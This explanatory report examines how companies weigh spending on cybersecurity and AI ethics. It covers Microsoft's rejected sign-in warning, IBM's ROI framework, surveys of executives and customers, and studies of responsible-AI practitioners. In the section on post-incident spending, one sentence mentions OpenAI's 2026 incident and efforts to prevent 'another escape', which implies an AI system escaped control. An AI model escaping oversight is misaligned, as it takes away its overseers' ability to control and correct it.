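CISA rejects the mean as a guide because extreme values distort it, but the median is a poor substitute because it ignores the rare disasters that an expected loss has to include. A company needs the mean for similar businesses, and a few hundred cases with such extreme values can't provide a precise one. Cybersecurity Dive reported on an analysis of the 103 largest incidents since 2015, whose costs ranged from 0.1 percent of a company's annual revenue to almost 100 times that revenue.

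Loss estimates based on surveys are worse, because one or two answers can produce most of a national total, as Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley showed in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). If one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, and the result is scaled up to 200 million people, that answer alone adds $10 billion. In a 2006 US government survey of identity theft, analysts discarded two of about 5,000 answers. Keeping them would have tripled the estimate. These errors don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero but anyone can report one that is far too high. The surveys in the paper mostly asked consumers, but the same arithmetic applies when a few companies suffer most of the losses.

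Many people who publish loss figures also have something to sell. CISA notes that security vendors tend to overstate the likelihood and severity of the problems their own tools find. Executives may distrust a security team's ROI calculation because they have seen too many from vendors.

More recent data are better but conflict. Cyentia's *IRIS 2025* (2025) reports that the median loss from a significant incident rose from $190,000 to almost $3 million over 15 years, and puts extreme losses at $32 million. The annual chance of an incident more than doubled for companies with less than $1 billion in revenue but halved for those with more than $100 billion. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025), based on the insurer's own claims, found that severity had fallen by more than half and credited large companies' accumulated spending on security. Both reports can be right because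 they cover different companies and periods. If Allianz's explanation holds, its findings are the kind of evidence that security teams usually lack, but a fall in severity alone can't show whether security improved or attackers changed what they do.

Insurance records have an advantage over surveys because insurers check losses before paying for them. Verizon (2026) reviewed about 70,000 US claims from 2019 to October 2025, of which about 38,000 led to recorded payments. These records still omit uninsured losses and most harm to outsiders. AI safety teams have nothing comparable for most of the harms they work on, so their ROI figures deserve at least as much suspicion as those from security teams.

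### Microsoft and the warning it turned down

Andrew Harris, a login security specialist at Microsoft, found a serious weakness in one of the company's sign-in products while investigating a 2016 breach. ProPublica reported in June 2024 that Harris spent several years asking Microsoft to fix it. Until a permanent fix was ready, Harris wanted the company to tell customers to turn off a popular feature that let them sign in once for all their programs. Harris did not ask for a larger team, but the changes would have taken engineers' time and removed some of the convenience that Microsoft was selling.

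Harris's argument was based on the harm to customers, especially federal agencies, whose secrets an intruder could steal while leaving almost no trace. Most of that loss would have fallen outside Microsoft.

The Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides which reported weaknesses the company will address, declined, reasoning that an attacker would first have to break into a customer's own servers. Harris then went to the managers of the sign-in product. By Harris's account, they agreed that the problem was huge but not that Microsoft should move quickly. They objected that a public warning would alert attackers, and that the interim fix would stop federal employees from using their mandatory smart cards to reach cloud services. They also feared losing a Pentagon contract worth billions of dollars and an advantage over Microsoft's competitor Okta. One manager called it "a business decision,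 not a technical one," Harris recalled.

Microsoft did not issue the warning or make a quick repair. It told Harris that it planned a replacement product, and began offering one in 2022. Harris left in August 2020. Four months later, news broke of the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian state hackers had used the weakness to steal data from agencies that included the National Nuclear Security Administration. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off the feature, as Harris had proposed three years earlier.

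Former employees told ProPublica that the problem went beyond one bad decision. The response center received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month and never had enough staff, so its people learned to look for reasons not to fix things. Product managers' pay depended on releasing new features that brought in revenue. One former member of the center said that people won promotions for launching something new in the cloud business, not for fixing security bugs. More money for the center would have done little to offset these incentives, because product teams had to make the repairs.

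Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. It said that protecting customers is its highest priority, and that its assessment of the issue had gone through multiple reviews and matched the industry consensus. The last point has some support. When the security firm CyberArk raised the same weakness with researchers from several companies in 2017, most of them were unconcerned. Much of ProPublica's account depends on Harris, who now works for a Microsoft competitor, although three former colleagues remembered hearing about the refusals at the time.

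It's hard to tell how much harm the interim fix would have prevented. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in 2021 that the attackers had used the weakness in 15 percent, or nine, of the 60 cases the company had identified. He acknowledged that there were certainly other victims. The attackers also had other ways in, and some customers would have ignored a warning.

The refusal does not seem to have hurt Microsoft much. The company won a share of the Pentagon's cloud business, and its stock rose 106 percent between December 2020 and June 2024, largely because of cloud computing and AI. Even with hindsight, a finance department looking only at Microsoft's interests could defend the decision, although the agencies that lost data could not.

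### The second intrusion

In 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion was preventable. It found that Microsoft had a corporate culture that "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management."

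The Board inferred this from Microsoft's decisions. In 2021, for instance, Microsoft stopped replacing certain old security keys by hand after the process was involved in a large outage, and then did not make an automatic method a priority. The hackers used a key from 2016. The Board also compared Microsoft with other large cloud companies and found that they had protections Microsoft lacked. That comparison is probably the strongest evidence of underfunding in the case, because it shows that competitors had decided the protections were worth paying for, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability.

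The Board recommended that Microsoft's leaders consider delaying new features across the company's cloud and other products until security had improved substantially, so that feature work and security work would not compete for the same people. It also wanted the chief executive to hold senior officers accountable for a public plan with deadlines.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told employees that when security conflicted with another priority, the answer was to "do security." Microsoft had already started its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. In May 2024 it announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on meeting security milestones, and that September it reported that it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the work. The staffing figure is Microsoft's own, and it measures effort rather than how much safer customers became. The pay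 change may matter more because it addresses the incentive that former employees had blamed. But it applies to top executives, and the managers who turned Harris down were several levels below them.

### Whether spending after an incident is a correction

A breach at another company can be a good reason to spend more, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a manager thinks the annual chance of a breach is either 1 percent or 5 percent, with equal probability, and then reads that one of 50 similar companies had a breach this year. If the chance were 5 percent, the manager should have expected two or three breaches. The news lowers the probability of the 5 percent figure from 50 percent to about 40 percent, and the manager's average estimate falls from 3 percent to 2.6 percent. A board that sees only the headline will probably raise its estimate, because the 49 companies without a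 breach don't make the news.

The breach may still teach the manager something else, such as a new method of attack or a higher cost than anyone had assumed. Budgets that followed this kind of information would also respond to private warnings and near misses, but at Microsoft they did not. Harris reported the weakness internally, CyberArk published it in 2017, and researchers at Mandiant demonstrated it publicly in 2019. Microsoft advised customers to turn off the feature only after an attack that made headlines around the world. The advice was sound and corrected a real gap, but publicity and visible damage seem to have determined its timing.

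Corrections like these can also be too narrow. Smith wrote that Microsoft had more than 500 employees working full time on the SolarWinds attack, but the 2023 intrusion succeeded through other failures in how the company verified identities. The Board pointed out that attackers had targeted identity systems in 2009 and 2011, and that all the other major cloud companies had since worked to redesign theirs. OpenAI's shift of resources toward safety after its 2026 incident could also be too narrow if the money goes mainly to preventing another escape.

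The effect can fade, too. In 2002 Microsoft's founder, Bill Gates, told all employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. Former employees told ProPublica that product divisions became more responsive at first, but that the response center's influence later declined.

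## IBM and Notre Dame's return-on-investment method for AI ethics

Most of the security executives Moore and colleagues interviewed did not calculate ROI. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame and IBM want companies to calculate it for AI ethics, IBM's term for work on privacy, fairness, transparency, misuse and related problems. In *The Return on Investment in AI Ethics*, Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues (2023) argue that an ordinary calculation leaves out much of the return on this work. Their Holistic Return on Ethics framework adds the value of a better reputation and of new capabilities. If they are right, some work that looks like a pure cost pays for itself, and a safety team can get it funded without asking managers to care about harm to people outside the company.

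### Three kinds of return

Economic return is what the company gains or saves directly, such as extra sales, avoided fines or cheaper capital. Reputational return comes from what shareholders, officials, employees and customers think of the company. Bevilacqua and colleagues suggest looking for it in press coverage, audit results, employer ratings and scores for environmental and social performance. They expect a better reputation to eventually make or save the company money, through loyal customers or employees who stay longer.

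The third kind of return comes from real options. A real option is a small investment that lets a company make a larger one later if the prospects look good. Suppose a company spends $300,000 on a trial version of a tool that monitors its AI products, and the trial has a 30 percent chance of working. If it works, the company can spend $1 million on a full version worth $3 million. If it fails, the company stops. The expected gain is $300,000, which is 30 percent of the $2 million profit on the full version, minus the cost of the trial. A company that skipped the trial and bought the full version from the start would expect to lose $100,000, because it would spend the $1 million even if the tool didn't work.

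In the framework, real options are mostly capabilities that make later projects possible or cheaper. For example, a company might build software to document its AI models for regulators and then use the same software to manage data in other products.

### The formula and who fills it in

IBM's *Holistic Return on AI Ethics Framework Calculator*, a free web page, combines the three returns:

ROI = [PV(Rᵉ + Rʳ + Rᶜ) − (I + Iᶜ)] / (I + Iᶜ)

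Here Rᵉ, Rʳ and Rᶜ are the economic, reputational and capability returns. I is the initial investment, and Iᶜ is the extra cost of building the capabilities. A company with several capability projects divides Iᶜ among them and adds up their returns. Without Rᶜ and Iᶜ, the formula gives the return from economic and reputational benefits, and removing Rʳ as well leaves ordinary ROI.

To calculate present value (PV), Bevilacqua and colleagues multiply a return that arrives in j years by (1 − r)^j, where r is the company's cost of capital, and then add up the years. The usual method in finance is to divide by (1 + r)^j. At a 10 percent cost of capital, the difference is small after one year, but their version makes a return ten years away worth about 10 percent less.

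The user has to supply every number: the returns for each year, the costs and the discount factor. IBM includes ten examples, and a disabled button marks a possible future feature for fetching inputs from outside sources. In most companies, the lawyers would probably estimate the fines and the finance department would set the discount factor. The ethics team would estimate much of the rest, including the figures its own budget request depends on.

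The formula also has no term for probability, so the paper's example counts a possible fine as if it were certain. A company with $100 million in revenue considers a $1 million platform for managing AI risks. Under the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law, it could face a fine of 6 percent of revenue, or $6 million, in the second year. At a 10 percent cost of capital, avoiding the fine is worth $5.4 million today, so the ROI is 440 percent. Favorable press coverage that the company values at $500,000 raises the ROI to 485 percent.

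Bevilacqua and colleagues call this example oversimplified. It assumes that the company would certainly pay the maximum fine without the platform and nothing with it. If the platform instead eliminated a 5 percent chance of the maximum fine, the economic benefit would be only $270,000 and the direct ROI would be −73 percent. That chance would have to be about 19 percent for the platform to pay for itself through avoided fines alone.

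In the last step of the example, the company spends another $300,000 to use the platform for software testing as well, which saves $450,000 in present value. The addition earns $150,000 more than it costs, but it lowers the overall ROI from 485 to 385 percent because its own return is lower. Ranking proposals by ROI would therefore count against the addition, as it can against any larger request.

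### When the soft figures decide

Suppose a company is considering a program to test its AI products for bias and privacy problems, at a total cost of $2 million. In present value, the program would bring $1.2 million of direct benefit, $0.9 million of reputational benefit and $0.8 million of option value.

| Returns counted | Total return | ROI |
|---|---|---|
| Direct only | $1.2 million | −40 percent |
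| Direct and reputational | $2.1 million | +5 percent |
| Direct and option value | $2.0 million | 0 percent |
| All three | $2.9 million | +45 percent |

Two finance departments with the same information could reach opposite decisions, depending on whether they accept the two least certain figures. These total $1.7 million, of which the program needs $0.8 million to break even. The ROI is 2.5 percent if both turn out half as large as the team estimated, and about −12 percent if they are a third as large.

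The team could also count the same money twice. Bevilacqua and colleagues list the cost of keeping employees and customers among the economic returns, and employee retention and brand loyalty among the reputational ones. If $500,000 of the program's reputational benefit is repeat business that the team has already counted as a direct return, counting it only once lowers the ROI from 45 to 20 percent.

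Leaving out the soft returns entirely would still be a mistake, because it means estimating them at zero, which is probably wrong for a company whose customers care about privacy. The framework is most useful for making a team write these figures down so that managers can argue about them. But it gives managers no way to check the figures, and Bevilacqua and colleagues acknowledge that the framework is "not backed by data."

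### From avoiding losses to creating value

The same group (Domin, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) went on to argue in *On the ROI of AI Ethics and Governance Investments* that companies should stop treating AI ethics mainly as a way to avoid losses. They called this a move from loss aversion to value generation, using "loss aversion" to mean avoiding losses rather than the psychological tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains.

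*Why invest in AI ethics and governance?*, which the group wrote for IBM's research arm, the IBM Institute for Business Value, in December 2024, lists two kinds of reasons for companies to invest. Some companies want to avoid losses by escaping fines and legal costs, calming worried stakeholders or keeping up with competitors. Investment can also create value by helping a company expand its use of AI, raise productivity or enter a new market. The authors accept that avoiding losses is a sensible place to start, partly because the results come quickly, but they argue that a company that stops there builds only what a regulator or customer demands and misses the chance to reuse what it builds.

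IBM and Notre Dame draw on conversations with more than 30 organizations. A senior vice president at the financial company Fidelity Investments told them that without a common foundation, a company pays to build separate controls for every project. Reggie Townsend, who leads data ethics at the software company SAS, said the work has to contribute to profit because "charity doesn't get funded for very long."

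The argument about reuse is the most convincing part, since a company can check it by counting the projects that use a tool and estimating what each would have paid for its own. Other items on the list are harder to value in money. The authors count protecting vulnerable individuals and communities as value generation, but most of that value goes to people outside the company. Unless those people are customers, or a regulator or journalist takes up their case, the company earns nothing from protecting them.

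Some managers don't justify AI ethics work by profit. For *Making Sense of AI Ethics and Governance Investments* (2025), Ganapini, Berente and colleagues interviewed 34 managers from various sectors about why their companies invest. Some gave instrumental reasons, such as compliance, risk management and market value. Others gave value-based reasons, saying that investing was the right thing to do or that it fitted the company's identity.

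Ganapini and colleagues found weaknesses in both instrumental and value-based reasons for investing in AI ethics. Managers with instrumental reasons tend to have measurable goals, and people see their work as effective. But they may ignore anything that doesn't bring a return soon. Employees or customers who think the company is insincere may also trust it less, which would reduce the return the company wanted. Managers with value-based reasons take a longer view and involve executives more, but they often fail to say what people should do.

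Ganapini and colleagues propose combining the two approaches, with values determining the goals and business reasoning supplying the measures and deadlines. This works well where the ethical choice is also profitable, as it often is with privacy. Where ethics and profit conflict, someone still has to decide which comes first. Microsoft's managers could have accepted both kinds of reason and still rejected Andrew Harris's warning, because it threatened a contract worth billions. The proposal is theoretical, and the researchers' interviews do not test whether companies that adopt it make different decisions.

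### IBM's survey of 915 executives

The group's main numerical evidence comes from *The AI ethics trust engine*, which the IBM Institute for Business Value published in October 2025. IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 915 executives in 18 industries and 19 locations. IBM divided their organizations into four groups by the share of AI spending that went to ethics, including staff, training, tools, consultants and research. The lowest group spent 5 percent or less, and the highest 10 percent or more.

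IBM then compared how much each group said AI had changed its operating profit. The highest group's figure was 34 percent above the lowest group's in 2023 and 30 percent above it on average over two years. These are relative differences, and the profit changes themselves are small. The chart that shows them runs only from 0 to 9 percent. If executives in the lowest group credited AI with a 5 percent rise in profit, a 30 percent gap would put the highest group at 6.5 percent.

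Sixty-one percent of executives also said ethics spending had increased trust, 57 percent that it had strengthened the company's reputation and 54 percent that it had reduced reputational risks. On average, executives credited it with a 22 percent improvement in customer satisfaction, retention and recommendation scores over 12 months, and a 14 percent improvement in fines and settlement costs.

These answers are self-reported. An executive has to guess how much of a year's profit came from AI, and one who approved a large ethics budget has a reason to guess high. The same person reports the spending and the result, so an optimistic executive can make the two look related even if they aren't.

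Even accurate survey answers would not show that ethics spending caused the profits. Profitable companies can afford more ethics work, and companies with long experience of AI probably have both better controls and better products. IBM writes that ethics spending explains only "a relatively modest portion" of AI's benefit and that the link most likely reflects how mature a company's use of AI is. That makes it hard to support the report's larger claim that the survey helps settle whether AI ethics is a business necessity.

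The survey also found that companies spent 7 percent of their AI budgets on ethics in 2024, while an earlier survey had projected 4.3 percent. IBM suggests that good early results led companies to spend more. But the two surveys may have covered different companies, and new regulations or cost overruns could also explain the difference.

IBM and Notre Dame had expected a broad approach to work best, and IBM reports that the survey confirms this. IBM grouped the companies by their reasons for investing and found a small group that pursued compliance, reputation, trust and growth together. That group expected the largest effect on operating margins, 17.2 percent, by 2027. This figure is a forecast by the people who chose the strategy, so it is better evidence of their confidence than of their results.

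IBM has a commercial interest in whether AI ethics spending brings a return because it sells AI governance software and consulting, and the report begins with a page on how IBM can help. IBM's AI Ethics Board sponsored the research, and the Notre Dame–IBM Tech Ethics Lab helped fund it. Three of the five people who wrote the framework worked at IBM. A company deciding on a budget should therefore give the numbers less weight than it would give those from an independent study, although IBM's involvement doesn't make them wrong.

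Sixty percent of the executives named a lack of money as a key obstacle, which seems to conflict with the claim that ethics pays for itself. IBM describes a vicious cycle in which companies can't justify the spending because they haven't yet shown its value. That may be right, but many finance departments may also have seen the business case and not believed it.

IBM Institute for Business Value's *AI in Motion* (2026), a survey of 1,006 executives, reports that companies with well-coordinated AI governance got a 15 percent greater increase in revenue from AI. Those companies were also 13 times more likely to be scaling up their use of AI, which could explain the extra revenue even if governance had no effect.

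### Whether customers and investors pay for safety

Independent evidence gives the commercial argument some support, mostly for privacy. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Among people who ranked both assistants, 59 percent trusted Anthropic's Claude more than OpenAI's ChatGPT, and 66 percent trusted it more than Google's Gemini. But Claude was the main assistant for only 7 percent of users, compared with 58 percent for ChatGPT.

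Trust may still help Claude earn money from its existing users. Thirty-four percent of them were on a paid plan, compared with 32 percent for ChatGPT and 18 percent for Gemini. But Claude's users tend to have higher incomes than Gemini's, and many use it for coding, so they might pay regardless of how safe they think it is. Seventy-six percent of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 percent of people who had heard of it but did not use it. If people learn to trust a product mainly by using it, trust is more likely to keep customers than to attract them.

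Zou also asked people to choose between hypothetical plans with different prices and privacy terms. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations. That would be a large return for a privacy team, although people often pay less in a real purchase than their survey answers suggest.

In an experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), users of personalized AI bid more for a privacy label than economic theory predicted. The label guaranteed that no data would leak, and participants could easily work out what a leak would cost them. A safety team can seldom promise anything so definite. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports that people who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay a monthly fee for an AI service, but trust did not predict how much they would pay. A better reputation might therefore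 bring a company more subscribers without letting it charge them more.

These studies measure trust, preferences and willingness to pay. They don't track whether sales rose or fewer customers left after companies increased safety spending. A safety team would need that evidence to fill in the calculator with confidence.

Customers also have trouble telling which companies have done real safety work. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares AI to a "market for lemons," the economist George Akerlof's term for a market where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Suppose customers would pay $100 a year more for an AI product they knew to be safer, but think only one in five companies that claim to offer one actually does. They will then pay only about $20 extra. If real safety work costs $50 per customer, an honest company loses $30 on each,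 while a company that only makes the claim gains $20.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a survey of 56 venture-capital investors in which 73 percent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 27 percent felt they had the expertise in-house. The paper's publisher, the Digital Trust Council, promotes independent certification as the remedy, so it has an interest in making the problem seem severe. Large business customers can also investigate for themselves. Fidelity reports that its clients increasingly ask how it uses and governs AI, and a supplier that can't answer may lose the contract.

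The framework's other promised commercial benefit, a lower cost of capital, has less support. Investors who own shares in many companies can diversify away the risk of an AI scandal at one of them, so they have little reason to demand a higher return from that company. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) tested four types of AI risk and found no reliable sign that investors earn a premium for bearing three of them. News about the fourth peaked mainly when governments were developing AI rules. A scandal can still lower a company's share price by reducing its expected profits, but a safety team would need better evidence to claim that its work will lower the cost of capital.

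### Which safety work earns a return

A team that has to justify its budget this way will find some projects much easier to defend than others. Bevilacqua and colleagues expect data privacy to bring mainly economic returns, fairness work mainly reputational ones, and better software mainly options. Compliance work is easy to defend because the law states the maximum fine, and tools are easy to defend because other teams can use them. Between two equally useful projects, the one more visible to customers has an advantage.

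Fairness work can already be difficult to price. In one of IBM's case studies, a team at a financial company reviewed all 165 features of a credit-scoring model and removed three that had no causal link to a person's ability to repay. The company's senior leader for AI governance justified such work on the grounds that it lowers reputational risk. IBM reports no cost or saving for the review, so readers can't calculate an ROI even for a success that IBM chose to publicize.

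Research on rare catastrophic failures is even harder to justify by ROI. Suppose a $2 million project would cut the chance of a disaster next year from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent. The disaster would cost the developer $1 billion, which is everything it owns, and would do $50 billion of harm in total. The project saves the developer an expected $500,000, for an ROI of −75 percent. If everyone's losses are counted, it saves an expected $25 million, for an ROI of 1,150 percent. A better reputation is unlikely to make up the difference, because customers can't see that a disaster has become slightly less likely. IBM advises users of the calculator to also consider society at large, but only as a qualitative addition to the ROI figure.

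Such research has its best chance of funding when a team presents it as a real option. The team can start with a small experiment and expand it only if the results are good, so managers don't have to approve a large program at the outset. The research may also produce something the company needs for its products. If better monitoring let a developer release a more capable model a month early, the team could claim part of that month's revenue as a capability return.

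But that makes the budget depend on whether the research helps launch something, which is one reason some practitioners worry that profit arguments distort their work. If a team instead discovered that a model was too dangerous to release, the company would lose revenue that its finance department can estimate fairly well. The disaster it avoided would count in the formula only as a small probability multiplied by the company's own share of the damage.

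## How responsible-AI staff argue for resources

Responsible-AI staff rarely have agreed-upon figures to enter into a calculator like IBM's. They get people, money and time mostly by persuading colleagues. Since 2019, researchers have published studies of how they do this.

### What 161 studies found

Deng and colleagues conducted the fullest review of this research. Between October 2024 and August 2025, they searched for peer-reviewed studies of industry practitioners. They started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Of the 161 papers they found, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Twenty-eight papers used surveys and 26 used workshops.

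More than 120 of the papers mention that responsible-AI work has low priority, which leaves teams short of engineers. They also lack designers, policy specialists and people who work with users, and the few who hold such posts often have little job security. Many practitioners work beyond their formal roles to fill the gaps, which leads to burnout. Some of their colleagues choose other projects because those have more resources.

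Start-ups have even less to spare. According to Deng and colleagues, Crockett and colleagues found in 2021 that people at small companies saw the point of checking their models for bias, but the pressure to survive left little room for it. *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024) cites a survey by Bessen and colleagues in which 58 percent of AI start-ups had adopted ethical principles. Some had taken costly steps to follow them, such as dropping training data or turning down business, and those with experience of privacy regulation were more likely to do so. These steps are better evidence that a company gives ethics priority than adopting principles, which costs little.

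Conditions have improved since the first studies. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), which drew on 35 interviews and a survey of 267 practitioners, comes from a period when most of this work was improvised. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019. Eleven of them did responsible-AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

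Since 2023, researchers have found more specialized roles and more routine testing. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people in the field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. But in interviews for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), another 26 practitioners described fairness losing out to missing features, delivery deadlines and model performance.

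### Winning support one person at a time

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. They call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because the workers had to establish new practices by persuasion, as they had no authority to require them.

Most colleagues were friendly and said they wanted to help, but product managers controlled the money and the engineers' time. If a dataset was flawed, an ethics worker might have to persuade the product team to pay for relabeling it out of the project's budget. One worker, whom Ali and colleagues call Dave, found out who had the most influence on a team before presenting results to it. Another, Ayesha, had to be careful not to message engineers too often.

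Results were inconsistent because a problem that one team fixed could go unaddressed in another. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships the work depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier staff had already tried.

Ali and colleagues also interviewed Siva, a director who did not work on ethics. Siva had never felt a need to consult the company's fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticized Siva's part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Siva also said a small team could not keep auditing every product. The interview is useful because Siva had no ethics budget to defend and still described a company in which product teams could ignore the fairness team.

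Employers seem to expect responsible-AI staff to argue for resources. For *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2023) studied 79 job postings and interviewed 14 practitioners. They list business acumen and managing priorities among the skills that responsible-AI managers need.

### Making the work easier

Deng and colleagues identify four arguments that practitioners use or recommend: the work will take little effort, it will pay off in the long run, customers want it, or regulation requires it or soon will. Much of the most direct evidence on these arguments comes from *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024). Wang, Datta and Dickerson interviewed 16 people at 13 companies in 2023 about what had actually raised the priority of responsible AI. All of them had some insight into or control over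 those decisions.

Several responsible-AI staff had succeeded by asking for less. One person at a healthcare company made a responsible-AI change while engineers were already adapting a product to new hardware. Another, at a social media company, negotiated "time-boxes", in which a team delays a launch by a fixed number of weeks and has to show that it is working on the problem. Teams accepted this because they knew when the delay would end. Requests seem to work best when the extra work fits into something the product team already has to do.

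But easy work isn't always the most useful. The social media employee said that correcting a model's outputs after training is easier across a company than changing how the model learns, because it involves fewer teams. An interviewee at a manufacturer described the responsible-AI team as "a steering wheel" rather than "a gate" but admitted that the team's compromises never lead to radical change.

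Saved time can also be a poor measure of what a request is worth. Suppose a safety team wants 20 weeks of engineering time to build a tool that cuts a bias check from four weeks to one. Only five of the company's 30 product teams run the check now, so the tool would save them 15 weeks in total, less than the time needed to build it. If all 30 teams start running the check because it is faster, total checking time rises from 20 weeks to 30, but six times as many products get checked.

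### Long-term profit and reputation

Practitioners often tell leaders that responsible AI keeps customers' trust, protects the brand and reduces legal risk. IBM's ROI calculator is meant to quantify most of these benefits, but a story about a failure may be more persuasive in meetings. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees asked questions such as "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" All 16 people Wang and colleagues interviewed named fear of bad press as a major motive, while good press motivated companies far less. One interviewee said that "the most effective thing was pointing to failures of other companies."

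The argument is likely to work best after a public failure at a similar company, as it did for security managers after the Anthem breach. It is also more persuasive in industries such as banking, where customers leave a company they don't trust.

Arguing for resources works badly when managers demand proof. James, an intern, worked at a company whose revenue depended on keeping users engaged. His job was to find evidence that the platform caused real-life harm, and to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the platform alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that concrete, and without it the company kept pursuing engagement by default. The company put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to reduce the harm, and the data they needed was hard to get from its existing systems.

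Fear of bad press can also discourage the work. The social media company in Wang and colleagues' study did some responsible-AI work but kept quiet about it and avoided visible changes, because it worried that journalists would find fault with them.

Five interviewees said they had more resources when the market was good. This suggests their companies treated responsible AI as something they could afford in good years rather than an investment that would pay for itself. But companies also cut product budgets in bad years, so the pattern alone doesn't show that they singled out responsible AI.

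### Customers who ask for it

Responsible-AI staff can tie their work to immediate revenue when customers ask for it. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which work on explaining AI systems gained support once teams could show that customers wanted it. An employee of a small hiring-software company told Wang and colleagues that its clients include small businesses that can't risk using biased systems, and that the company would get no customers if it didn't earn their trust.

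Customer demand is persuasive when buyers know what to ask for and can buy elsewhere. It should matter most to young companies, which depend heavily on other organizations because so much threatens their survival (*Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

One of the two studies also shows that people can approve of a practice without being likely to adopt it. *Mind The Gap* (Schor and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 40 people who design or build automated systems. Of the 36 who answered the question, 30 agreed that making systems transparent to users is important. But when the survey listed specific features from an industry standard, such as interactive training material, at most 14 of the 40 said they were likely to provide any one of the four more demanding features. Participants named a lack of resources and incentives as obstacles. Many also found the standard vague or unsuitable,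 so weak demand was probably only part of the reason.

The people an AI system harms are often not its customers, as when an employer buys hiring software that is biased against some job applicants. Customers may also have different priorities from practitioners. Jakesch and colleagues found in 2022 that practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the general public was more inclined to prioritize safety and privacy. A team that uses customer demand to justify its budget will probably find privacy work easier to fund than fairness work.

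### Present and future regulation

Nearly all of the people Wang and colleagues interviewed cited legal compliance as a reason for companies to act. One, at a large electronics company, said liability could run to billions of dollars. Another, at a financial company, said the company already followed stricter rules than the law required, because the law might change. Companies also act voluntarily in the hope of persuading regulators that stricter rules are unnecessary.

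Deng and colleagues conclude that the argument is particularly effective in companies with established legal and compliance departments, because executives already pay attention to those departments. The responsible-AI team can use the legal department's influence instead of building its own.

But legal risk can also be a reason to do less responsible-AI work. One interviewee was unsure whether the work might itself create legal risk. Testing for bias can produce records of problems that the company then has to explain. Another interviewee feared that voluntary measures would conflict with future rules. Some laws restrict collecting data on characteristics such as gender, which makes unfair treatment harder to measure. One practitioner got around this by collecting people's pronouns instead.

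Even when the regulatory argument succeeds, the team may get a new duty without the staff to carry it out, unless the law also requires the company to provide resources. Deng and colleagues found that in finance, human resources and healthcare, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it.

### Whether profit arguments hollow out the work

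Some researchers think profit-based arguments for funding responsible-AI work damage that work. Deng and colleagues cite several papers that describe companies using fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, or adopting ethical practices only when they suit the business. Practitioners in many of the studies said profit-based justifications were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change.

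Wang and colleagues interviewed someone at a manufacturer who was dealing with a team that wanted to collect as much data as possible. The interviewee told the team that making its product more transparent would get people to talk more, which would bring in more data. If the team agreed, users would get better explanations, but the company would also collect more information about them, which could reduce their privacy.

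Profit arguments help even less when the best solution is to build nothing. Several people told Ali and colleagues about an ethical problem whose solution was not to use AI for the feature.

People who defend making a business case for responsible-AI work argue that no company will pay for it otherwise. One of the people Wang and colleagues interviewed said that "you need revenue to pay for the people" who will solve the problem. Another doubted that any company would care much about fairness until neglecting it cost money. Two thought that even a commitment made for show could lead to real action, perhaps because staff can later ask executives to honor it.

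This is a good reason to use profit arguments to get a team started, but it doesn't show that the team will be free to work on the most serious harms afterward. Practitioners also blamed box-ticking on a lack of time and staff, which weakens the objection. A team that refused to mention profit and got no money might do even more superficial work. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare teams with similar budgets but different justifications, and count how often each team changed, delayed or stopped a product. Deng and colleagues describe no such comparison.

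Dave wanted a chief executive to make ethics or fairness one of the company's main performance measures. Staff could then do the work without showing each quarter that it served some other goal. But a measure can encourage box-ticking. When ethics workers recommended software for checking how well a model worked for different groups, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no clear answer.

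### The missing comparison with product teams

Only two of the 161 papers report controlled experiments, so most of what researchers know about these arguments comes from people's accounts of their own work. Wang and colleagues found participants partly through personal networks and asked mainly about successes, so an argument that worked at their participants' companies may have failed at many others. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of nondisclosure agreements or other legal concerns. Those who declined may have had better or worse experiences than those who took part.

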